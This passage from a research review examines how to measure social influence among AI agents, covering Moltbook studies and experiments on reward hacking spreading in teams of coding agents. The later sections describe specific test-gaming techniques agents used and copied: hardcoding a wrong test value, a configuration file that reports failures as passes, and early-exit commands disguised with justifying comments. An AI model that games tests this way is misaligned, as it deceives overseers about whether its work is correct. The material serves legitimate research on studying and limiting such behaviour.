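GPT-4o-mini scored ego, its followees and the two-step accounts, so errors that are related across the three groups would bias the estimate. For example, GPT-4o-mini gave one text a score of 30 partly because it mentioned adventure and archaeology, which it treated as masculine themes. If several connected agents started posting about archaeology, GPT-4o-mini might lower all their scores, even if nothing else about their language changed. If the topic spread from agent to agent, the estimate would reflect the spread of a topic rather than of a gendered style. If the agents took it up independently, the estimated influence would be spurious.

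The researchers validated the scoring on posts by 1,000 human Twitter users, half of them women. GPT-4o-mini identified the user's gender correctly in 84% of cases. When they repeated the test, 97.4% of users received the same gender label and 85.4% received exactly the same score. The scoring model therefore adds little random error, but it would also be this consistent if it applied the same stereotype every time. The test also compared different people, whereas the regression relies on changes in the same agent from week to week, which the model may measure poorly.

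A second language model would be only a partial check, because different models often make the same mistakes. Human raters who did not know which agents were connected would be a better check, at least for a sample of the texts. Researchers could also measure style in posts about a single topic, so that a change of subject would not be mistaken for a change in gendered language.

### Data that would test the instrument

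The most useful data would be a record of every post that each agent saw. Coppolillo and colleagues recommend that platforms keep such logs for auditing. Researchers could use them to exclude from the instrument any account whose posts ego had seen, either directly or through a repost. They could also test the instrument on weeks in which ego saw nothing from its followees. If the two-step average still predicted ego's language in those weeks, it would have to be connected to ego by another route.

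The existing data would allow some simpler tests. Researchers could fix each agent's followees at the start of a window, so that new follows could not change the averages, and use only weeks with real texts. They could also replace ego's two-step accounts with the two-step accounts of an unconnected agent that writes about the same topics. If these predicted ego's language about as well as ego's own two-step accounts, shared topics would be a more likely explanation than influence.

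Using the two-step accounts' backstories as the instrument would be closer to the original method, since people wrote them before the agents began to post. But backstories do not change, so if the follow ties were also fixed, the agent effects would absorb the instrument, just as pair effects absorb a fixed gene. A better instrument would vary over time for reasons unrelated to the agents' interests. Chirper could create one by randomly choosing which posts to offer each followee, recording the choices and keeping those posts out of ego's feed. The instrument would then be the language of the posts offered to ego's followees, instead of the language of the accounts those followees follow.

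## Moltbook: an outage, wake-up timers and agents that sort themselves

Moltbook is a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in topical communities, comment and vote, but people are only supposed to watch. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer. In the forum's first 100 days, about 179,000 agents wrote 3.1 million posts.

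Almost at once, people claimed that behaviour was spreading between agents on Moltbook. Within days, agents were posting about their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and joining a mock religion called Crustafarianism. Every post has a public time stamp, so anyone can see a theme appear in one account and then in hundreds. But the public data do not include what each agent read or what its owner told it to do.

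Repeated posting by a few accounts can look like an idea spreading between agents. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a search of posts up to 18 March for texts that urge agents to repost them or to rewrite their own instructions. After removing one spam campaign, which halved the 1.4 million posts, the researchers found about 2,000 suspicious posts by about 400 authors. In each group of matching posts, one or a few agents had written nearly everything, and new posts stopped soon after those agents did. A keyword search would miss ideas that agents passed on in other words.

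### Sorting, and responses that do not last

In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how similar in meaning posts were within 42 communities over 18 weeks. Similarity rose significantly in 12 communities and fell significantly in 8. None of the 12 still showed significant convergence when the researchers looked only at agents active in at least 10 of the weeks, who should have converged most if agents were adapting to one another. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to posts in the community they joined (0.47, where 1 is most similar) than to those in another community picked at random (0.34).

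The researchers conclude that agents sort themselves into communities that suit them. The result for newcomers is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because an agent usually reads the feed before it posts, so its first post may already be a response to what it read. Li, Han and colleagues found that public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' similarity, and that even agents with uninformative profiles arrived similar. They infer that sorting goes beyond stated interests, but immediate imitation would produce the same result, as would owners' private instructions, which the data do not include. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile, which also makes a deliberate choice of community less likely.

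The lack of convergence among long-staying agents is better evidence, though only against lasting change. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting change after a single contact. They compared each post an agent commented on with about 20 of that agent's own posts from before the comment and about 20 from after. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post commented on than the earlier ones were. The results largely overlapped with those for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The researchers call this "interaction without influence". However, averaging over 20 posts hides brief effects. If a comment raised the similarity of only the agent's next post by 0.10, the average would rise by 0.005.

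Agents do respond to the sentiment of the messages they reply to. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, used a language model to label 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. The last row of the table shows the mix of labels that replies to negative messages would have if the labels of all replies were shuffled at random.

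| Message that the agent answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Negative, with shuffled labels | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

In Ben chaabane and colleagues' data, replies to negative messages are negative 10 percentage points more often, and positive 10 points less often, than they would be by chance. This could be contagion, or the replies may be negative because they discuss the same unpleasant subject. The paper emphasises that most of these replies are neutral and concludes that agents neutralise negativity, but about as many would be neutral if the replies were randomly shuffled. There was no sign of delayed spread, since the sentiment of posts predicted the next day's comments no better than it predicted the same day's.

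These findings are compatible if agents respond to what they see during a session and carry little of it into later ones. A study of spread on Moltbook should therefore measure ego's behaviour in the session when ego could have read alter's post. It also needs an outside source of variation in what ego reads.

### The shutdown

In its first week, Moltbook suffered a security breach and went offline. Ning Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the shutdown lasted about 44 hours and ended on 3 February. The forum had reset every agent's access token, so agents could not post again until their owners reconnected them.

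Li used the shutdown to test a method for detecting human control. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at more regular intervals than one whose owner prompts it by hand. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. Li classed accounts with ratios below 0.5 as autonomous and those with ratios above 1.0 as human-influenced. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. An owner has to notice that the forum is back before reconnecting an agent, so a quick return suggests that an attentive person is behind the account, though not that the person writes its posts.

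Inconsistencies in the paper make these figures less reliable. Elsewhere it gives the overall share of irregular accounts as 54.8%, which would shrink the gap from 51 percentage points to 33. It also says in one place that human-run accounts returned first, and in another that timer-driven ones did.

The shutdown may have created some of the irregularity. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, its record might contain 20 four-hour intervals and one 44-hour gap from the shutdown. The mean interval would be 5.9 hours and the standard deviation 8.5 hours. The ratio of standard deviation to mean would be 1.4, so the method would classify a perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second, but doesn't mention removing the interval that spans the shutdown. Accounts that returned within six hours were probably more likely to have such a gap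 than accounts that first posted later.

The dates are uncertain too. The methods section gives 31 January as the start, which would make the shutdown 68 hours long, but a start on 1 February fits the 44 hours. Li's data include 101 comments from 2 February, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a post from that day, so the shutdown may have been incomplete.

Even with exact dates, the shutdown would be a poor instrument for spread because it stopped egos and alters from posting at the same time, so no egos kept posting without their alters. Some agents returned before others after the restart, but the timing depended on their owners. The share of promotional posts rose from 20.1% before the breach to 28.0% after the restart, probably because owners with something to sell reconnected sooner. Alters that returned early therefore differed in what they posted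 as well as when, which violates the independence assumption.

For the same reason, the shutdown cannot show whether people or agents drove the viral themes. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06%, and Li infers that people had sustained the theme. But if agents had been copying it from one another's recent posts, the interruption could also have caused this drop, because new posts would have replaced the old ones in the feed before most agents returned.

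### A proposal: the chance timing of a wake-up

OpenClaw has a timer, called the heartbeat, that wakes an agent at fixed intervals to work through a checklist. An agent that joins Moltbook adds an item to this checklist, which is to download a file from the forum and follow the instructions in it. The agent checks the feed, may comment or post, and then stops. At first agents were meant to visit about every four hours, but on 5 February the forum changed this to every 30 minutes.

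When ego wakes depends on when its owner started the program, which normally has nothing to do with when alter posts. It is therefore partly chance whether ego wakes while alter's post is still easy to find. No published study appears to have used this timing as an instrument, so what follows is a proposal with invented numbers.

Suppose egos wake every 30 minutes and a new post stays on the first page of the feed for 6 minutes. For each post by an alter, the instrument Z is 1 if ego's next scheduled wake-up comes within 6 minutes of the post, and 0 otherwise. If the timing is random, Z is 1 for 6/30, or 20%, of egos. The outcome is whether ego, in its first session after the post appears, uses an exploit the post describes.

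| | Egos that read the post | Egos that use the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Wake within 6 minutes (Z = 1) | 80% | 5.0% |
| Wake later (Z = 0) | 10% | 3.6% |
| Difference | 70 points | 1.4 points |

The first stage is 0.70 and the reduced form is 0.014, so reading the post raises ego's chance of using the exploit by 0.014/0.70, or 2 percentage points. The researcher would need nearly 5,000 independent ego-post pairs for the reduced form to be twice its standard error.

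Like the Facebook experiment that withheld stories from some users, the timer changes what ego sees without changing what alter does. It also allows a placebo test: a post that appears just after ego's session should not predict anything ego did during it. The timer does not require lasting ties between agents. This suits Moltbook, where Ning Li estimates that 85.9% of first contacts came through new posts in the feed.

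It is less clear how many agents follow their timers. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for a four-hour rhythm in the forum's first week. The rhythm's strength was 0.03 on a scale from 0 (activity spread evenly over the cycle) to 1 (all activity at the same point in it). Agents waking at different times could explain this result, which would be encouraging because a researcher cannot compare egos that all wake together. But the result would be the same if few agents used their timers, and Eziz could not observe individual wake-ups to tell which explanation was right.

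Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post, and attribute this to automated accounts that are always on. But agents that wake on timers could respond just as quickly. If 10,000 agents wake every 30 minutes at unrelated times, one wakes every 0.18 seconds on average. A more serious limitation is that few accounts stay active for long. Price and colleagues found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last recorded activity, so the design would apply only to the minority that stay active.

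In the closest existing study, Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks before and after the change to 30-minute visits. The share of posts that received a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. But the change applied to all agents, so there was no comparison group. According to Ning Li, four accounts also flooded the forum with 118,199 comments on the same day as the change.

### Threats to the timing design

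An owner who notices an interesting post by alter may wake ego by hand to respond to it, so ego's activity then depends on the post. The researcher can avoid this by defining Z from ego's scheduled wake-up, which the owner's intervention does not change. But schedules are rarely public. A researcher who infers them from ego's posts would see only the sessions in which ego posted, and alter's post may have caused ego to post.

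Hidden human control also changes what the estimate means. If an owner reads alter's post and tells ego to copy it, the behaviour has spread through a person. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) presents a method for estimating a treatment's effect on people on platforms that mix them with AI accounts. The researcher doesn't need to know which accounts are human, but treatment must be random and each account's probability of being human must be known.

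A simplified version shows how this might help on Moltbook. Suppose the effect of reading a post is 0.05 in a group where people control 20% of accounts, and 0.02 in a group where they control 80%. If the effect is *h* for human-controlled accounts and *a* for autonomous ones in both groups, then

0.2*h* + 0.8*a* = 0.05  
0.8*h* + 0.2*a* = 0.02

The solution is *h* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.06. Overman and colleagues tested their full method on a simulated platform. To use it on Moltbook, researchers would first need reliable estimates of the probability that a human controls an account, which irregular posting times do not provide.

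Price and colleagues found that 54.8% of posts were made within one six-hour window of the day, and OpenClaw lets owners restrict wake-ups to certain local hours. Egos that wake soon after a post may therefore share the alter's time zone, and perhaps its language and news. Comparing only egos due to wake within the same half-hour would largely remove this problem.

The researcher should also compare only egos with the same interval. OpenClaw's default is 30 minutes, or an hour for agents that use certain kinds of login to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. With a 6-minute window, an agent that wakes hourly has a 10% chance of waking in time, compared with 20% for one that wakes every 30 minutes. If the researcher mixed the two groups, Z would partly indicate which company's model ego runs on.

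**Feed ranking.** If the feed favours popular posts, a post that many agents have already copied stays visible longer. Egos that wake later then see it too, which weakens the first stage. The researcher should fix the window in advance, because a window fitted to each post's popularity would depend on how far the post had spread.

Measuring exposure is also difficult. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated accounts, records the visible posts only when its software checks the feed. If the records missed half of all exposures in both groups, the first stage would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and the estimated effect would double. An ego that wakes in time also sees everything else on the page. If several agents are posting about the same exploit, the design measures the combined effect of their posts, not of alter's alone.

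The evidence conflicts on how many agents each person runs. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 8 of 106,916 linked X accounts controlled more than one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71.1% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, so one person could have created many of them. Ning Li cites the security firm Wiz's finding that about 17,000 people ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. An operator who starts a batch of agents with one script may give them the same instructions and closely spaced wake-ups. If ego always wakes two minutes after alter, Z will predict similar behaviour even if ego never reads alter's posts.

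Fixed timers cause a related problem even when alter and ego have different owners. If both wake every 30 minutes and alter posts only when awake, the gap between alter's posts and ego's wake-ups hardly changes. An ego that catches one of alter's posts therefore tends to catch all of them. The instrument then stays nearly constant across sessions, like a gene, instead of varying like daily rainfall, so the estimate includes influence from earlier sessions. This matters less for agents that start each session without their earlier conversation history, an option that OpenClaw offers.

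Moltbook could solve the problem by adding a random delay to each visit and recording which posts it then showed. Drawing a new delay for each visit would make Z independent of the owner, the time zone and earlier exposure. The delay would need to be an explicit step in the file that agents download, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents followed such steps but ignored general advice.

### An outage at one model provider

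An outage at a company that supplies models would be closer to rain in another city than the Moltbook shutdown was, because ego could still act. Suppose alters running on one company's model stop posting for two hours while egos running on another company's model keep running. The instrument is the outage, the first stage is the drop in alters' posts that ego reads, and the reduced form is the change in ego's behaviour. This design is also a proposal.

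Moltbook is poorly suited to this design. Only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profile, so a researcher could not tell which alters the outage had taken offline. Most agents also find posts through the feed instead of following particular accounts. An outage would therefore change what all the remaining egos see in much the same way, and the researcher could only compare behaviour before and after it. The design would work better in a network with fixed ties, where some egos mainly read agents on the affected model and others do not.

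Exclusion would be doubtful even there. An outage stops all of the alters' activities at once and also makes room for other posts. If 40% of posts disappear, the rest stay on the first page for 10 minutes instead of 6, so an ego may change because it reads more posts by other agents, not because it reads fewer by its alter. Owners may also switch the silenced agents to another model, and the egos may start discussing the outage. As with weather, precision would depend on the number of separate outages, not the number of agents silenced.

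## Planted cheats in teams of coding agents

Moltbook's timers could at best give researchers some chance variation in what agents read, but a researcher who runs the agents can choose what they read. Vaid (2026) did this in 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy a teammate's cheat, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked, and most ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

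Each agent received a programming problem whose visible test file contained one wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write ABORT and explain why if they could not finish. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent made it pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

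Agents in teams could also open a file showing what teammates had submitted in the previous round. Most entries were labelled "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The automatic check thus accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions, much as the grader in the DeepMind swarm rewarded the exploit. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models then checked every flagged submission for cheating without knowing its experimental condition.

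### Who decided what ego saw

The main comparisons look alike, but Vaid controlled ego's exposure in only some of them.

| Comparison | Egos that cheat, exposed | Egos that cheat, not exposed | What determined exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record, or none | 96% | 44% | Vaid's assignment |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, or an empty record | 70% | 32% | Vaid's assignment |
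| A live teammate had cheated, or none had | 94% | 4% | The teammates' behaviour |
| A neighbour in a network of 256 had cheated, or none had | 44% | 2% | Mostly the neighbours' behaviour |

For the comparison in the first row, Vaid put zero, one, two or three accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each condition. The groups ran on the same model and worked on the same set of problems, so neither homophily nor a common cause can explain the 52-point gap. Reflection cannot explain it either, because a planted entry does not respond to ego. If the agents are treated as independent observations, the 95% confidence interval is about 41 to 64 points.

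Vaid also kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled accepted, and most copied it when it was labelled rejected. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer chose the label, and 34% of agents cheated after the reviewer had rejected the cheat. That result has no good comparison group, because the reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. Even if the reviewer had accepted more of them, the label would have depended on its opinion of the code, which ego might share.

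In the live teams, the gap between exposed and unexposed egos was 90 points instead of 52. Exposed egos cheated at nearly the same rate in both cases (94% and 96%), so the difference comes from the unexposed ones. In the live teams, 33% cheated before anyone had seen a teammate's work, but egos whose teammates all stayed honest cheated only 4% of the time, so they were not typical.

Differences between the problems may explain this. Suppose agents cheat 80% of the time on tempting problems, which make up two-fifths of the total, and 2% of the time on the rest, for an average of 33%. Suppose also that no agent influences another. In a team of four, almost every ego with a tempting problem has a cheating teammate, and few of the others do. In the next round, 74% of egos with a cheating teammate would cheat, compared with 2% of the rest. The real problems did differ in the network experiment,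 where agents cheated on one of the two and never on the other. Some of the extra 38 points may still be genuine influence rather than bias, because honest teammates may have discouraged cheating.

### Assignment as a perfect instrument

Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, treat direct control as the special case in which the instrument fully determines the behaviour or exposure it is meant to change, which statisticians call perfect compliance. The first stage is then 1, and the Wald ratio is simply the reduced form:

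0.52 / 1 = 0.52.

Exclusion also stops being a separate assumption, because the assignment and the exposure are the same thing.

Vaid's control was not quite complete, since an agent could ignore the file, but the correction is small. Only 4% of agents with a cheat in the record stayed honest. If agents that ignored the file cheated 44% of the time, like those with no cheat to see, then at most 0.04/0.56, or about 7%, can have ignored it. The effect of reading the cheat is then between 52 and 56 percentage points.

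Indirect designs need far larger samples. On Facebook, Eckles and colleagues made small changes to how comments appeared to encourage people to respond to friends' posts. They kept the changes small so that these would affect the person who had posted only through the responses. But the changes raised responses by only 0.2% to 1.3%, and the study used data on 48.9 million users. Vaid's comparison of zero cheats with one needed 156 agents.

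One of Vaid's experiments has the structure of an instrumental-variable design. An agent (alter) solved a problem while shown either a teammate's accepted cheat or an empty record, and then wrote notes. A fresh agent (ego) solved a second problem with only those notes. Vaid assigned what alter saw but not whether it cheated, so what alter saw can serve as the instrument. To estimate how alter's cheating affects ego's, a researcher could divide the difference in egos' cheating rates between the two conditions by the difference in alters'. Exclusion would fail if alters that didn't cheat still described the teammate's cheat in their notes, which the researcher could check by reading them. Vaid compares the conditions directly, which measures whether showing alter a cheat can affect ego, which never saw it.

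The same distinction matters for the second row of the table, where agents that saw an accepted cheat on one problem were 38 percentage points more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation. The increase could come from having seen a cheat or from having cheated. Exposure on the first problem is a poor instrument for separating the two, because exclusion would require that seeing a cheat affects the second problem only through the agent's own cheating on the first.

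### What spread through the networks

The network experiment ran 12 networks of 256 positions each for four rounds. In the clustered networks, agents sat on a triangular lattice with wrapped edges, so each had six neighbours. The other networks had random links. In each network, Vaid planted one cheater and a number of honest agents that either stayed silent or posted warnings, which left 191 live agents.

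Vaid chose only the first cheater. After that, exposure depended on what live agents did, and many cheated without being influenced by the planted one. In the first round 11% of agents cheated, or about 21 in a network of 191, although the planted cheater had only six neighbours in a clustered network.

The gap between 44% and 2% could therefore partly reflect things other than influence. Eight networks worked on the problem that tempted agents to cheat, and four worked on the problem where nobody cheated. If the 2% covers both problems, those four networks lower it for reasons unrelated to influence. Warnings are a local common cause, since they can keep both ego and its neighbours honest. Ego can also cause its own exposure. If it cheats in round 2 and a neighbour copies it in round 3, that neighbour counts as ego's exposure in round 4.

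Comparing agents within one network and one round would remove differences between problems. Because the live agents are all copies of one model, which of them cheats first is also largely due to chance. But the comparison would not remove the effects of warnings and feedback.

### A proposal: the planted cheater's position

A researcher could use the planted cheater's position as an instrument for exposure to live cheating. The position would have to be random, and Vaid does not report in the main text how the positions were chosen. Vaid did not carry out the analysis proposed below.

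The planted cheater's neighbours see the planted cheat directly, so comparing them with other agents needs no instrument. Egos two steps away cannot see the planted cheat, but they are more likely than others to have a live neighbour that copied it, so the instrument is whether ego sits two steps from the planted cheater. The first stage is the increase in ego's chance of having a cheating live neighbour, and the reduced form is the increase in ego's own cheating one round later.

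On the lattice, 12 positions are two steps from the planted cheater. Six of them touch one of the cheater's neighbours, and the other six touch two. Suppose agents cheat 11% of the time without exposure and 44% of the time after seeing a cheat, and that all six of ego's neighbours are live. The chance that at least one of them cheats is

- far from the planted cheater: 1 − 0.89⁶ = 0.50
- two steps away, touching one of its neighbours: 1 − 0.89⁵ × 0.56 = 0.69
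- two steps away, touching two of its neighbours: 1 − 0.89⁴ × 0.56² = 0.80

The average first stage is therefore about 24 points, but it shrinks quickly as cheating from other sources becomes more common. If 30% of agents were cheating anyway, most egos would already have a cheating neighbour, and the first stage would be only about 3 points.

The position also stays the same for all four rounds, as a gene does through life, so an estimate for the last round would include influence from earlier ones. The researcher should therefore use only the first round in which the copied cheat can reach agents two steps away. The instrument is also strongest in that round.

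Counting ego's cheating neighbours, instead of recording only whether ego has any, would slow the loss of instrument strength. But the usual regression would assume that each additional cheat has the same effect. In Vaid's assigned comparison, one cheat brought the rate to 96%, so a second could hardly add as much. *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers* (2026) shows how to use random assignment to test whether an assumed form of exposure fits the data.

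**Independence.** Even when the cheater's position is chosen at random, agents with more neighbours in an irregular network are more likely to be near it, and they also read more work by others. Borusyak and Hull (2020), in *Non-Random Exposure to Exogenous Shocks*, give a general remedy, which is to simulate many random positions, calculate each agent's average value of the instrument, and subtract it from the actual value. When they applied this correction to high-speed rail in China, an apparently large effect of better market access on employment disappeared. On the lattice, the average is the same at every position, so the correction does not change the estimate.

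The **exclusion** condition requires that the planted cheat affect agents two steps away only through their neighbours' cheating. A neighbour that stays honest could violate this by describing the cheat in a note or warning others about it. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) makes the general point that sorting units by their exposure to treated peers does not separate the effects of peers' behaviour from more direct effects of the treatment.

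Warnings could bias the estimate badly because they strongly affect cheating. In Vaid's experiments, they cut the odds of cheating by 96% (an odds ratio of 0.04). If half of agents would cheat without a warning, about 4% would cheat after one; if 90% would cheat without a warning, about 26% would cheat after one. Warnings worked before the system had accepted the cheat and largely failed afterwards.

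Suppose the planted cheat makes a neighbour 33 points more likely to cheat and 10 points more likely to post a warning. If a neighbour's cheat raises ego's chance of cheating by 50 points and a warning lowers it by 40, the reduced form is

0.33 × 0.50 − 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.125.

Dividing by 0.33 gives 0.38 instead of the true 0.50. Using only the networks whose honest agents stayed silent would remove the planted warnings, but it would leave fewer networks, and live agents might still describe the cheat in their notes.

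Twelve networks is a small sample, and the four in which nobody cheated add almost no information. If the other eight were all lattices, at most 96 live agents would be two steps from a planted cheater. Random links would put more agents at that distance, but the first stage would be weaker because most of them would be linked to only one of the cheater's neighbours. With the lattices' first stage of 24 points and a true effect of 40 points, the reduced form would be about 10 points, roughly twice its standard error if the agents were independent. But agents in a network influence one another, so they are not independent. Researchers often avoid this problem by treating separate schools or villages as independent observations. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes an anti-bullying experiment that encouraged randomly chosen students in 56 schools to take a stand against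 conflict.

Randomisation inference would at least give an accurate p-value. The researcher keeps the observed behaviour fixed, moves each planted cheater to a random position in the data, recalculates the difference between agents two steps away and the rest, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these random placements that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Comparisons between whole networks are more limited because there are so few networks. If four of the eight were clustered and four were random, there would be only 70 ways to assign them, so even the most extreme result would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.03.

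### Planted behaviour has to be realistic

Another of Vaid's experiments provides the best argument for studying live agents. Agents copied a cheat written by a real agent in 48 of 84 cases, but copied one written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Vaid controlled both comparisons. A researcher who used only the experimenters' version would have got a precise, unconfounded estimate that was less than a quarter of the rate for real cheats.

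Psychologists have used actors as false peers since the 1950s, and Eckles and colleagues argue that such designs often cannot show how people respond to their existing peers. This problem is easier to solve with AI agents, because researchers can save a real agent's work and show it to randomly chosen agents. Vaid did this in several experiments, using code from a cheater in the live teams. But saved code cannot answer ego's messages or change in response to a warning, so it reproduces only part of a live teammate's behaviour.

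In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cheat instead. They gave small open models synthetic documents about weaknesses in testing software, then rewarded them for passing a grader that had those weaknesses. One of these source agents, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, learned mainly to add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. Another, based on Gemma-3-12B, learned to end the test process before any test could fail.

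Fourteen other models then saw 3, 5 or 10 of a source agent's passing submissions before writing their own code for 163 problems. No target model cheated more than 2.1% of the time when the source agents had received only one of the two kinds of training. The researchers chose what each target saw, as in Vaid's assigned comparisons, so they didn't need an instrument.

The researchers also tested how the early-exit cheat spread along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, where each agent read the previous agent's passing submissions. Over six steps, the agents increasingly placed the exit command inside normal-looking code and added comments to justify it. The table shows how often some of the target models cheated after seeing ten submissions.

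| Target model | Configuration-file cheat | Original early-exit cheat | Early-exit cheat from the sixth agent in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The underlying exploit in the last two columns is the same, but Qwen3-235B adopted the later version more than five times as often. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the comments, because the model that wrote the code and the rest of the code also changed. Even so, it shows that an estimate for a crude planted cheat may not predict how often agents adopt the versions they develop among themselves.

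Hu and colleagues also derive when a rare cheat will grow along such a chain. Let k be the number of submissions that each agent sees, θ₁ its chance of cheating when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u₀ its chance of passing when none is. If a small share x of the shared submissions are cheats, an agent sees one with probability of about kx and copies it with probability θ₁. Dividing by the pass rate gives the share of cheats among the next agent's passing submissions, about R·x, where

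R = k·θ₁ / u₀.

The cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.10, R is 0.63 when agents pass 80% of the time and 1.67 when they pass 30% of the time. The same response to a cheat can therefore let it die out on easy tasks but spread on hard ones, because hard tasks have fewer honest solutions.

### Why the two studies rank models differently

In Vaid's experiment, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated almost every time after seeing an accepted cheat. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the most resistant models, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of cases after seeing the configuration-file cheat. The two studies shared no target models, so different model versions could explain part of the difference.

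The tasks also differed. Vaid's record showed code for the same problem that ego was solving, so ego could copy it directly. Hu and colleagues showed code for other problems, so a target had to recognise the method and apply it to a new problem. They suggest that the configuration file spread more easily than the exit command because it resembled reusable test infrastructure. Vaid's agents also had an explicit rule against cheating and an honest alternative. Hu and colleagues' prompt included neither, so a model could have added the file without breaking any stated rule.

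The ranking changes even within the study by Hu and colleagues. On first attempts, Llama-3.3-70B never adopted the configuration-file cheat from submitted code. When Llama instead implemented a plan written by the same source agent, it cheated on 16% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4.7. How easily a model picks up a cheat therefore depends on how the cheat reaches it, which matters when using differences between models as instruments.

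After seeing the configuration-file cheat, GPT-5.5 cheated less than 1% of the time on its first attempt, but in 14% to 25% of cases when it could use test feedback to revise failed code. The feedback rates cover only cases in which the first attempt failed. This excludes agents whose first attempt was a successful cheat, which may be why the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 when it sees ten submissions falls from 85% on first attempts to 18% during feedback. The feedback rates cannot be used to rank models, because each covers a different selection of problems.

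### When an experiment is enough

A researcher who wants to know how ego responds to what it sees, and can assign what it sees, does not need an instrument. An instrument is useful when the researcher can influence alter's behaviour but not set it, or when the data come from a system that has already run. The planted position fits the second case, so it might yield some information from Vaid's existing networks, but it would be a poor choice for a new experiment.

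A new experiment could instead randomise exposure at every step. Each of Vaid's agents had its own copy of the record, so software could toss a coin for each neighbour of each live cheat and, on tails, leave the cheat out of that neighbour's file. If 21 agents cheated in one round, each with six neighbours, a single network would give up to 126 random exposures, compared with one random position for the planted cheater. The cheats would be real, and the researcher would know why one agent saw a cheat and another did not. Replacing each omitted cheat with an honest submission would keep the file the same length, but the experiment would then compare seeing a cheat with seeing honest work, rather than with seeing nothing.

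Such an experiment would still not show how often agents meet cheats when nobody controls the record. Hu and colleagues gave coordinating agents a choice of four coders, and several of them sent more tasks to a cheating coder than to an otherwise matched honest one, because the cheating coder's submissions passed more often. In a running system, cheating can therefore bring an agent a larger share of the work and lead more agents to read its code. Coin tosses remove that advantage so that the researcher can measure the response to each cheat. The researcher would therefore have to measure exposure separately, in a system that assigns its own work.

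## The underlying model as the equivalent of a gene

The language model that runs an AI agent is the closest thing it has to a gene. An operator chooses the model before the agent meets its peers, and the model shapes nearly everything the agent does. Reading other agents' posts does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so ego cannot influence alter's model the way it can influence alter's behaviour. A researcher could therefore use alter's model as an instrument, comparing egos whose alters run on a model that often cheats with egos whose alters run on one that rarely does. No published study appears to have done this, so the designs below are proposals.

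### Large differences between a few models

Relevance is the easiest condition to meet. Vaid found that when models could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 96% of cases, gpt-4.1 in 86% and gpt-5.6-terra in 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Changing alter's model could therefore give a far stronger first stage than any gene did in Framingham.

Monotonicity is less secure, because a model that makes alter more likely to cheat on one task may make it less likely to cheat on another. When no cheat was visible, gpt-4.1 cheated less often than gpt-5.6-terra (9% against 17%), but when one accepted cheat was visible, it cheated more often. The first difference could be chance, but the ranking of models also changed between Vaid's experiments and those of Hu and colleagues.

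The number of models matters more than the number of agents. All 100 agents in the DeepMind swarm ran on one model, as did all the agents in Vaid's first 14 experiments, so neither allows a comparison between models. Two models allow only one comparison, even with thousands of agents, and the models differ in many ways besides their tendency to cheat.

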